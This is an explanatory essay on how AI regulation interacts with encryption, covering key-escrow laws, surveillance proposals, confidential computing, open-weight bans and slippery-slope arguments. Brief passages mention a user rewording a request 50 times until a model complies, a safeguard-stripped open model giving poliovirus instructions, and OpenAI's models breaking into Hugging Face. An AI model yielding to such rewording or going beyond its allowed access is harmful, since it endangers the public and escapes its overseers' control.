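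For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny any of this. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the tribunal had planned to hear the campaigners' case on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could argue in open court about an order that nobody would acknowledge. Three judges confirmed on 19 November 2026, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), that the government had given Apple a notice. They thought official confirmation would tell hostile people little they did not already know, partly because government sources had briefed newspapers about it. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, wrote "We all kind of knew this" in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026).

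The contents of the notice are still secret. The government says it "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help the police, but Apple had that ability only for customers who left the setting off. Liberty (2026) announced a new challenge in August, in which Apple questions whether the Act allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. The tribunal should hear those arguments in the first half of 2027. If Apple loses, the government could use the same power against other services designed so that the provider does not hold the keys.

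Under a separate power in the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. For an end-to-end encrypted app, that would probably mean client-side scanning. A minister told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom could require this only where it was technically feasible, but the Act does not exempt encrypted services.

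### The United States and Canada

A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build in a way for the police to tap calls, but it does not make them decrypt a message when only the customer has the key. In 2020 the Republican senators Lindsey Graham, Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn proposed the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which would have required companies to be able to decrypt data when they received a warrant. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption in the services it covered.

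The STOP CSAM Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would restrict encryption less directly, by letting victims of child abuse sue technology companies that knowingly or recklessly helped their abusers. Offering encryption could not be the sole basis for a claim, but a victim's lawyers could use it as evidence. A small company might drop end-to-end encryption to avoid an expensive trial, a risk that a large company might accept. Like the AI bills, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

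Canada's Bill C-2, a border-security bill introduced by the government in June 2025, would let ministers order electronic services to build and maintain ways for the authorities to get information. A company would not have to comply if doing so would introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its encryption. In October 2025 the government moved many of the border measures into another bill but left the access powers in C-2. Critics objected that the cabinet could define a systemic vulnerability by regulation. A definition covering any function that could expose every user would rule out a ghost user (a hidden participant added to an encrypted chat), but one covering only functions that weaken the cipher itself would not.

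## Why encryption comes up in debates about AI

The encryption laws in the previous section are aimed mainly at child abuse, terrorism and ordinary crime. Explicit proposals to restrict civilian encryption because of AI are hard to find, even among people who want the strictest controls on AI.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is secretly continuing the most advanced AI research after a halt. None would restrict encryption, although one might expect a plan for catching secret research to do so. The methods include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, the interception of communications, and software that watches researchers' work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. Under the draft treaty behind the list, *An International Agreement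 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors would try to keep their checks on researchers non-invasive.

Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chip factories, large buyers of AI chips and data centres would register and accept inspections. Critics have called it a "global panopticon", while Scott Alexander defends it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, so inspectors could leave private machines alone. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would also stop companies from keeping people's conversations with consumer AI.

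These schemes themselves need strong encryption. Plan A's chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses cryptography in several of its methods, and expresses the hope that AI systems could one day review sensitive information without revealing it to the inspectors.

The nearest thing to exceptional access for AI is a chip that checks its own computations for signs of misuse. Ball objects that this would put a government-mandated security flaw in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a back door for watching everything people do with it. *Compute Monitoring*, from a Harvard law journal, similarly warns that a government could order cloud companies to decrypt the customer data they encrypt.

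### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for near-total surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

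Nuclear weapons could have been a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass.

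Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that the world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

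Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and if each destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive. Punishment would not deter them. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few attackers a future technology would need. The remaining option is to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

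He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom writes that such a state would not need to "crack ciphers", because it could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. It could therefore leave encryption legal. Banning encryption would not help a state detect a man who told nobody what he was building in his garage. The argument supports surveillance of physical actions much more directly than it supports limits on encryption.

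Bostrom's argument also depends on a technology being hugely destructive, easy to use and made from common ingredients, with defences arriving too late. He leaves open whether any such technology exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to feel confident that none does. He wants governments to consider building the surveillance system in advance because it would take years, and they could have only days to respond once someone published a blog post explaining how to misuse a new discovery. He accepts that a system kept on standby might help a future tyrant, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk. For the near term he suggests narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

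Errors would be a serious problem even with honest officials. Suppose the system searched a world of 8 billion people for 8,000 potential attackers and wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000. It would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every attacker. Bostrom expects the public to accept imprisoning that many people after a few cities had been destroyed. The public seems very unlikely to accept it beforehand, but Bostrom argues that the system must be ready by then. If the system also missed one attacker in a thousand, eight would get through.

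AI would also remove the need for willing staff, which has traditionally limited surveillance. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, notes that 1% of East Germans served as informants on top of the secret police's full-time staff. AI agents could do that work without leaking documents or refusing illegal orders.

Surveillance might even create the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want destruction. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The novel illustrates the mechanism vividly but isn't evidence of how common it is. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments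 know which research to avoid. The map would need guarding, because an attacker could use it to find dangerous technologies.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all future technologies. He still takes it seriously, and imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have lived safely for a long time and have never seen a fire, so they have no evidence that the surface could burn. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight.

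Nielsen also asks whether somebody could design surveillance that demonstrably protects liberty. He thinks better systems are possible because most existing ones have had little outside oversight, but he offers no design.

### Private AI services and the search for misuse

Encryption is in much more immediate conflict with an AI company's efforts to detect dangerous requests. The company or its software has to read a customer's question to notice that it asks how to culture a pathogen.

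AI companies already monitor what users write. Alexander describes a shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Monitoring gave OpenAI a chance to warn the police, which a fully private service would not have had, but someone still had to judge the posts correctly.

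Running a model on one's own computer keeps questions private, but the largest models need a data centre. A company that runs a model for its users can promise not to keep records. Proton, which sells privacy software, says its assistant Lumo keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot read them. But encrypting saved chats does not by itself hide a new question from the server that answers it, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer may be able to read the data then.

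Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. Suppose Anna wants to ask a large model about an illness without letting the data centre's owner see the question:

1. The chip closes off part of its memory from the rest of the machine, including the owner's own software.
2. It calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the program loaded there and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
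3. Anna's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program outside experts have inspected.
4. If the two match, the phone encrypts her question so that only the closed-off program can read it. The model answers inside the protected area, and the program encrypts the reply.

Anna has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who inspected the program, rather than the data centre's owner. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous year's edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, described confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips as the only cryptographic approach then usable with large models, but not a complete solution. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, worked only for small models.

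Encryption that prevents the company from reading Anna's question also prevents it from reading a question about nerve gas. The model's refusal training would still work, because it is part of the model. But the company could not see that a customer had tried 50 wordings until the model complied, so it could not close the account or fix the weakness.

The company could put a filter inside the protected area that reported only the conversations it flagged. This would be client-side scanning done in the data centre, and it would raise the same dispute over who writes the list of forbidden subjects. If the company published the filter, Anna could at least find out which program was reading her question. The filter would not affect someone who ran an open-weight model at home. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors who relied on reading requests would have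 to cover almost every suitable cluster to be confident that nobody was using one for forbidden research.

Lawyers have looked for a compromise in older American laws. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) starts with the rule that companies must report child abuse images they find but need not search for them. Appeals courts have upheld that rule partly because the Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not searches that a company chooses to make. Congress could similarly require AI companies to report attempts to build biological weapons. But a company that would rather not find such attempts can stop looking, or encrypt its service so that it cannot look.

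The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, noting that the government still needed legal process to get the records. Conversations with an AI model can reveal far more than a bank statement. In 2018 the Court protected mobile phone location records after considering how revealing the data was, how much it covered, and whether people could avoid giving it. De Mello Barreto thinks all three considerations count against blanket monitoring of AI chats, although the last is the weakest for now because people choose what they type.

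The suggested answer is a narrow duty to keep and scan readable records of chats. Software would scan only for listed catastrophic dangers, companies would delete the other records after a fixed time, police could not use the results to prosecute lesser offences, and users could sue over improper access. These limits would protect customers of ordinary services quite well. But if the duty applied to every provider, a service that could not read its customers' chats would be illegal, even without an explicit ban on encryption. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by applying the duty only to models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. A clinic, for example, could then still use a weaker model through a fully private service.

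### Assistants that read the messages

An AI assistant can expose an encrypted message even when encryption is unrestricted. For example, Anna sends Ben "Meet at six" through an end-to-end encrypted app, and his phone decrypts it. Ben uses an AI assistant to manage his calendar. His phone is too weak to run a large model, so the assistant sends the text of the message to a company's server. The company now has the message, even though the app's encryption worked as intended.

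In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), researchers at New York University and Cornell worried most that people would no longer be able to count on end-to-end encryption throughout a service, and that it would become "merely a bonus feature" that companies routinely gave up for convenience.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed their paper in January 2025 in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. He distinguishes a company's promises from the technical guarantee, which is only that a message stays unreadable on its way between the phones. A customer who reads that a company "can't decrypt the data" will probably expect more than that. If the customer's phone then uploads the decrypted text to another of the company's servers, the promise is doubtful even though the technical guarantee still holds.

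Consent is difficult because Anna did not choose Ben's assistant. If each of the other 19 people in a 20-person group chat has an independent 10% chance of using an assistant that uploads messages, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^19, or about 86%. Even if Anna turned off every AI feature on her own phone, someone else's assistant would probably still upload her messages.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies much the same idea as confidential computing to Apple's own servers. The servers run only approved software and keep no data after answering a request, and each connection goes to a different, randomly chosen machine. A public log records the approved programs, so Apple can't quietly add another. Green considers this much better than sending readable text to an ordinary server but "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", since it depends on Apple getting a lot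 of complicated hardware and software right.

He worries more about whom the assistant will work for. To comply with laws that require them to find grooming or hate speech in private messages, companies need software that understands conversations, which they have resisted building. A capable assistant would already have that ability. The police could ask it whether its owner had cheated on their taxes, and the state could say this respected privacy because no officer had read anything. Running the model on the phone or in protected hardware would not prevent this, because the question would go to a program allowed to read everything.

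Green was describing a possible future, and a court could still require a warrant for each such question. But the British notice to Apple shows that a government will use its powers over a company to seek access to customers' data. An assistant that police could question would give them more than a ghost user would, because it could search years of old messages as well as new ones.

### AI and the search for new attacks

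Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI model good enough at mathematics can weaken it by finding a faster method. An important target is lattice cryptography, which governments and companies are adopting because a large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key methods. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here with hundreds of dimensions, and breaking the encryption amounts to finding particular points in the grid. In August 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published two standards based on lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

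A faster method of attacking encryption can be a major theoretical advance and still be too slow to use. Suppose the obvious way to solve a problem of size n takes 2^n steps. For n = 1,024, that is about 10^308. If an AI model found a method that took only n^(log₂ n) steps, the number would fall to 1,024^10, or about 10^30. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

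Other researchers might then improve the method, so this danger is a reason to strengthen civilian encryption. Waiting until an attack is practical would be risky, because a spy who records Anna's messages today can decrypt them once a method exists. Key escrow would make such a discovery more damaging, because anyone who broke the escrow agency's encryption could read all the messages they had recorded, instead of attacking each conversation separately.

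Supporters of limits on AI models can point to the same danger. A company that finds an attack with a closed model can warn the public before anyone uses the attack. If an equally capable model had open weights, a criminal group could look for attacks privately, and defenders might learn of one only after the group had used it.

### How far the comparison with the 1990s holds

Opponents of controls on AI models often say that governments are repeating the mistakes they made with encryption. Coin Center compares limits on open-weight models with the Clipper chip, an American key-escrow device that criminals and hostile states were never going to adopt. It calls rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". It also sees open AI and strong encryption as parts of the same fight over whether a lawful technology may exist without a way for the government to take control.

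Open-weight models have a lot in common with encryption software once the files are public. The encryption program PGP crossed borders despite US export rules, and a published model can spread the same way. Restrictions also fall first on people who obey the law. A ban on American open-weight models would handicap American developers against Chinese ones, much as the export rules handicapped American software companies.

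Before publication, encryption software is much harder to control than a frontier model. Phil Zimmermann could write PGP on a home computer, and the government had no realistic way to stop other programmers from doing the same. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. The ideas behind the models are harder to control. Scher cites research showing that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight would cost $320,000 at the price Alexander quotes, $40,000 a chip. A rule against publishing research on AI methods would therefore face much the same problems as the old rules on encryption, but a rule about training the largest models might not.

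Closed models have no real counterpart in the encryption dispute. Nobody could withdraw PGP from the people who had it, but Anthropic cut off every user of Fable and Mythos within hours of the June 2026 export order. A government that controls access to a hosted model can withdraw that access or restore it.

The 40-bit limit on freely exported encryption also became more restrictive each year, because faster computers made the permitted products easier to break and therefore less useful. A compute threshold, by contrast, becomes more lenient over time unless somebody lowers it, because better training methods make the models below it more capable.

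Encryption and AI differ most in what they can do. Encryption can hide a criminal's plans but can't write them or carry them out, whereas a capable AI model might do both. Encryption mostly protects its users, including banks and hospitals, so the 1990s controls on it directly reduced security. AI models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, but the same model may help an attacker just as much. The experience of the 1990s is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government can recall a published model, but a much weaker reason to think that publishing one is safe.

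The victory of the 1990s also did less for privacy than people usually suppose. In the speech *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), the president of the messaging service Signal, argues that the American government stopped restricting encryption but let companies collect as much personal data as they liked. Companies quickly encrypted card payments, but the large email services did not make private messages end-to-end encrypted. Her example is Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter get an abortion. Key evidence came from unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta gave the police. Whittaker thinks AI makes this worse because companies want ever more data for their models. A right to publish model weights could also do less for privacy than people hope, since someone who can't afford the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs will keep typing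 private questions into a company's website.

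## Does one restriction lead to the next?

Each of the three restrictions would be a separate law, but critics fear that a government that adopted one would end up needing the others. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A licence limits frontier AI to a few approved builders. It fails if somebody else can publish an equally capable model, so the government bans publication.
2. The ban on publication fails if people pass the files to each other, so the government forbids private copies too.
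3. Police cannot find private copies in encrypted storage and traffic, so the government demands a way to read both.

Some people who worry about AI accept much of this reasoning but dislike its conclusion. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, argues that restrictions on open models would have to be global and that somebody would probably leak closed models anyway, so keeping nearly everyone from having a copy would require severe penalties and intensive surveillance. The writer does not advocate any of these measures and considers open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods. The post discusses surveillance in general and does not mention encryption.

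A government whose rule is failing can also tolerate the failure or repeal the rule. In June, Anthropic argued against the order on Fable by pointing out that other companies' models could do the same things. The Next Web noted that the July letter defending open weights relied on the same idea, that restricting one kind of model takes the capability away only from people who obey. Anthropic and the letter used this idea to argue for fewer restrictions, but a security official could use it to argue for more.

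### A licence with a free rival

A government that licenses frontier developers may be able to tolerate open-weight models that are some months behind. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that if the leading closed models were under control, the lag would give their developers about six months to warn everyone and prepare. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports that AI safety researchers gave much the same answer in August 2024. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in closed models, which would leave time to deal with it in open ones.

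The writer still worried that a company might keep a worrying result to itself, and that researchers disagreed about what would count as serious evidence. One publisher who kept publishing would undo everyone else's restraint, and governments would have less than a year to negotiate a worldwide rule. The worry about secrecy is now somewhat weaker, because OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and several bills in Congress would make reporting serious incidents compulsory. Time is still a problem, because governments could not negotiate and enforce a global treaty in six months.

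A commenter on the post adds that a published model can gain abilities later. Meta published the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025 anyone could cheaply teach it to reason at length before answering, using about 1,000 worked examples, which had not been possible when it came out. A model could therefore pass its tests, be published and become dangerous a year later. The commenter would base limits on training computation instead of present abilities, but that would also stop many harmless models.

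Testing open and closed models alike would avoid a general ban on publication, though some models would still be banned. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls banning open models a terrible idea, but says that reviews must include a ban on models that fail them to be effective. A university's model for reading medical scans would pass. The government would have to keep far fewer files out of circulation than under a general ban, and how many would depend on how strict the tests were.

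So far the American government has not gone from restricting closed models to restricting open ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the government's August plan for voluntary reviews exempted open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This happened just after Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models, when the pressure to extend the restrictions should have been strong. Leicht doubts that governments will stay so tolerant once criminals get hold of highly capable models.

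### Removing models from hosts and businesses

MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that had failed their tests could work without a search for private copies. People would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. The models would circulate only illegally, and ordinary companies would not want them. He points out that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images, although some people break those laws.

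*We Have No Plan* uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Decades of copyright law have not prevented widespread piracy, and child abuse images remain available in most countries despite severe penalties.

The two disagree mainly about what a ban has to achieve. If DoorDash stopped using a forbidden model, MacCarthy could call the ban a success even if thousands of hobbyists kept copies. The post concerns a harm that a single copy could cause, so by its standard the ban would have failed. MacCarthy gives no figures on how well the older bans work. He is largely right about models the size of K3, but wrong about one that fits on a laptop, because its owner can pass it on with a USB stick.

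In one of MacCarthy's own examples, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model produced instructions. MacCarthy doesn't report whether they would have worked, but if they would, taking the model off Hugging Face wouldn't stop people who already had a copy from using it.

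To deal with servers and developers abroad, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scam centres. The US government seems to be settling for partial control. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. The American response consisted of limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic competitors.

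### How police enforce bans on other files

Copyright owners mostly go after the places where people find files. American law protects a hosting company from liability if it removes a pirated film when the owner complains, and does not require the company to search for others. Piracy continues, but Netflix earns tens of billions of dollars a year, and by MacCarthy's standard that outcome is a success.

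Police pursue child abuse images much harder, since possessing them is a crime. They use companies' reports, payment records, undercover officers and searches of seized computers. In 2019 American, British and South Korean authorities announced the arrests of at least 337 users of a site hidden on Tor, a network that encrypts connections and conceals where they come from. Investigators had traced the users' Bitcoin payments without needing to break Tor's encryption. British law also makes it a crime to refuse a formal order to hand over a password, which puts pressure on a suspect without weakening anyone else's encryption.

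But these are also the files governments most often cite when they ask for access to encrypted messages, as they did in the European talks that failed in December. So critics are right that seriously enforcing a ban on files creates pressure on encryption. That pressure has existed for about three decades, but end-to-end encryption is still legal in the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, despite the British order to Apple.

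Reading people's messages would also be a poor way to find AI models. Software can recognise a known photo even after slight cropping, but retraining or compressing a model changes nearly every number in the file, so a simple fingerprint no longer matches. The sender could also encrypt the file before the messaging app scanned it, or hand over a hard drive in person. A ban on encrypted messaging would therefore mostly catch careless people, and a government determined to find every copy would have to search homes and computers.

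### Fraud and a pathogen

How far a government feels it has to go depends on whether it can tolerate the copies a ban misses. Suppose 2,000 criminal groups would use a model that is good at fraud, each causing $1 million in losses. If a ban enforced only against hosts and cloud companies stops 95% of them, losses fall from $2 billion to $100 million. The police would still have to deal with the remaining 100 groups, but nobody would search every phone in the country to catch them.

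Those groups also leave traces. If each needed 64 chips for a month at $3 an hour, it would pay about $138,000, usually to a cloud company that keeps records of its customers. Another comment on *We Have No Plan* makes the general point that open weights give a small group the model, but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. The comment draws on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

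The commenter adds that giving clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, and some help when an experiment goes wrong, would take very little computing. Suppose 100 people would use a different model to attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success. Without a ban, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the ban stops 95 of them, the chance falls to about 5%. A 5% chance of a man-made pandemic is still intolerable, so the government has a strong reason to look for the last five people.

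| | Fraud | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no ban | $2 billion | 63% chance of an attack succeeding |
| Harm if the ban stops 95% of users | $100 million | 5% chance |
| Computing power needed | Large, usually rented | Small, possibly one computer |
| Can society recover from what the ban misses? | Usually | Perhaps not |

The real chance of a successful attack would probably be higher, because someone planning mass murder is less likely to be put off by a ban than someone looking for easy money. If the ban stopped only 60 of the 100, the chance would still be 33%.

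The critics' argument that one restriction leads to the next is therefore much stronger for the pathogen than for the fraud, and the danger from pathogens is plausible. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, in 2025, the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make biological weapons.

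Even in this case, the argument supports a ban on publishing that particular model better than it supports limits on encryption. Only a rule that applies before the first upload can keep the file from all 100 people. Once the model is published, someone can run it at home without sending any messages for the police to read. Checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA would be more useful to the government than limits on encryption. A frightened government might still demand access to encrypted data, even if that would not work.

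### How a weak ban can gain support for a strict one

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains how one restriction could lead politically to another even if nobody planned it. Some voters oppose a ban, but once it is law they dislike seeing it flouted more than they dislike the ban itself, so they support stricter enforcement. His example is marijuana. The table applies his made-up percentages to open-weight models, with a light ban that covers only companies and a strict ban that allows searches of private devices.

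| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No ban | Light ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | No ban | Strict ban | Light ban |
| 20% | Light ban | No ban | Strict ban |
| 10% | Light ban | Strict ban | No ban |
| 10% | Strict ban | No ban | Light ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Light ban | No ban |

Suppose any change needs 55% of the vote. A proposal to go straight from no ban to a strict one gets 50% and fails. A light ban gets 60% and passes. Once it is law, a proposal to make it strict also gets 60%, because the 20% who wanted no ban at all now prefer strict enforcement to a law that people ignore. Repealing the strict ban would then get only 50% and fail.

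The result depends heavily on that 20%. If half of those voters cared more about privacy than about obedience to the law, the strict ban would get 50% and fail. Nobody has measured how many voters feel this way about AI models.

Volokh's historical example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. William Howard Taft opposed the ban before it became law, yet as chief justice in 1928 he wrote the Supreme Court opinion that let federal agents tap bootleggers' telephones without a warrant. Critics of AI restrictions predict a similar progression. The wiretap ruling is also an example of how a power created to enforce a ban can outlast it, since Prohibition ended in 1933 and the ruling stood until 1967.

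Governments also sometimes loosen restrictions. The Atlantic Council compares the alarm over open weights with the US government's earlier alarm over encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. When export rules failed to stop the spread of encryption, the government relaxed them and did not go on to ban domestic use.

Volokh advises people who support only the light measure to ask what enforcement problems it will cause and whether they can secure a promise against the harsher one from the start. A law on dangerous models could state that it does not authorise scanning of private devices or any duty to weaken encryption. A later legislature could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly. To keep a testing rule from turning into a licence, Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, similarly recommends that CAISI, a civilian office, do most of the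 tests without classifying them.

Leicht expects restrictions to accumulate too, but mainly on companies. Officials will first ask whether users can strip the safeguards from an open model, then whether foreigners can distil a closed one, whether paying customers can get past its safeguards, and whether thieves can copy it from a poorly guarded data centre. Each question is reasonable, and each leads to another permission that a developer or cloud company must seek. He thinks governments can control AI more easily than they controlled encryption because AI depends on large data centres and on investors. If he is right, governments may have little need to inspect people's phones.

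### Who supports which restriction

The table is based on public statements. An empty cell means that the organisation has not addressed the subject in its statements on AI policy, though it may have done so elsewhere.

| | Who may build or release frontier AI | Open weights | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for licences in 2023, now wants mandatory testing | Opposes prohibition, wants a national framework | |
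| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with government power to block | Opposes a general ban, wants the same tests as for closed models | |
| Microsoft | Proposed licences in 2023 | Opposes prohibition | Opposed hidden police access to chats in 2019 |
| Nvidia | | Opposes prohibition | Opposes back doors in chips |
| EFF | Accepts limited rules if real risks justify them | Opposes limits on publishing unclassified software | Opposes restrictions |
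| ControlAI | Licences for training, data centres and applications | | |
| a16z | Regulate harmful use, not development | Opposes bans and "bans in disguise" | |
| US officials | Disclaim licensing, but have held back models | Exempt from voluntary review, with limits proposed on Chinese models | Divided |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree more about testing than about what should happen when a model fails. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. OpenAI published a blueprint the same month, but its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance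 of Frontier AI*. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules that included evaluation gates before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

OpenAI signed the July letter on open weights despite its warnings to Washington about powerful open models. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI has not explained what that framework would let a developer publish.

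Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm whose founders gave the accounts of the May 2024 White House meetings, is the most consistent opponent of AI restrictions in the table. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) describe the firm's policy as "Ban the bans". They also warn against rules that open developers cannot obey, such as a duty to revoke a user's licence, since open-source licences are irrevocable. The firm invests in companies that build on open models.

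Nvidia's view on encryption comes from a dispute about chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as proof that built-in government access creates a central weakness. Nvidia therefore also opposes letting governments halt the chips that run dangerous models, which some advocates see as an alternative to watching people.

American officials have taken conflicting positions. The order disclaiming mandatory licences came ten days before the letter requiring Anthropic to obtain one. On encryption, the senators' 2020 decryption bill conflicts with later advice from the government's cybersecurity agency.

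Nobody in the table asks for all three restrictions. ControlAI comes closest to accepting the step from limiting frontier AI to banning open weights. Its policy brief doesn't mention open weights, but it would require applicants for a training licence to have a procedure for shutting the system down, and a developer can't guarantee a shutdown once strangers have copies. Alexander reports that a few AI safety groups have proposed policies that would effectively rule out open weights, and that all of them describe this loss as collateral damage.
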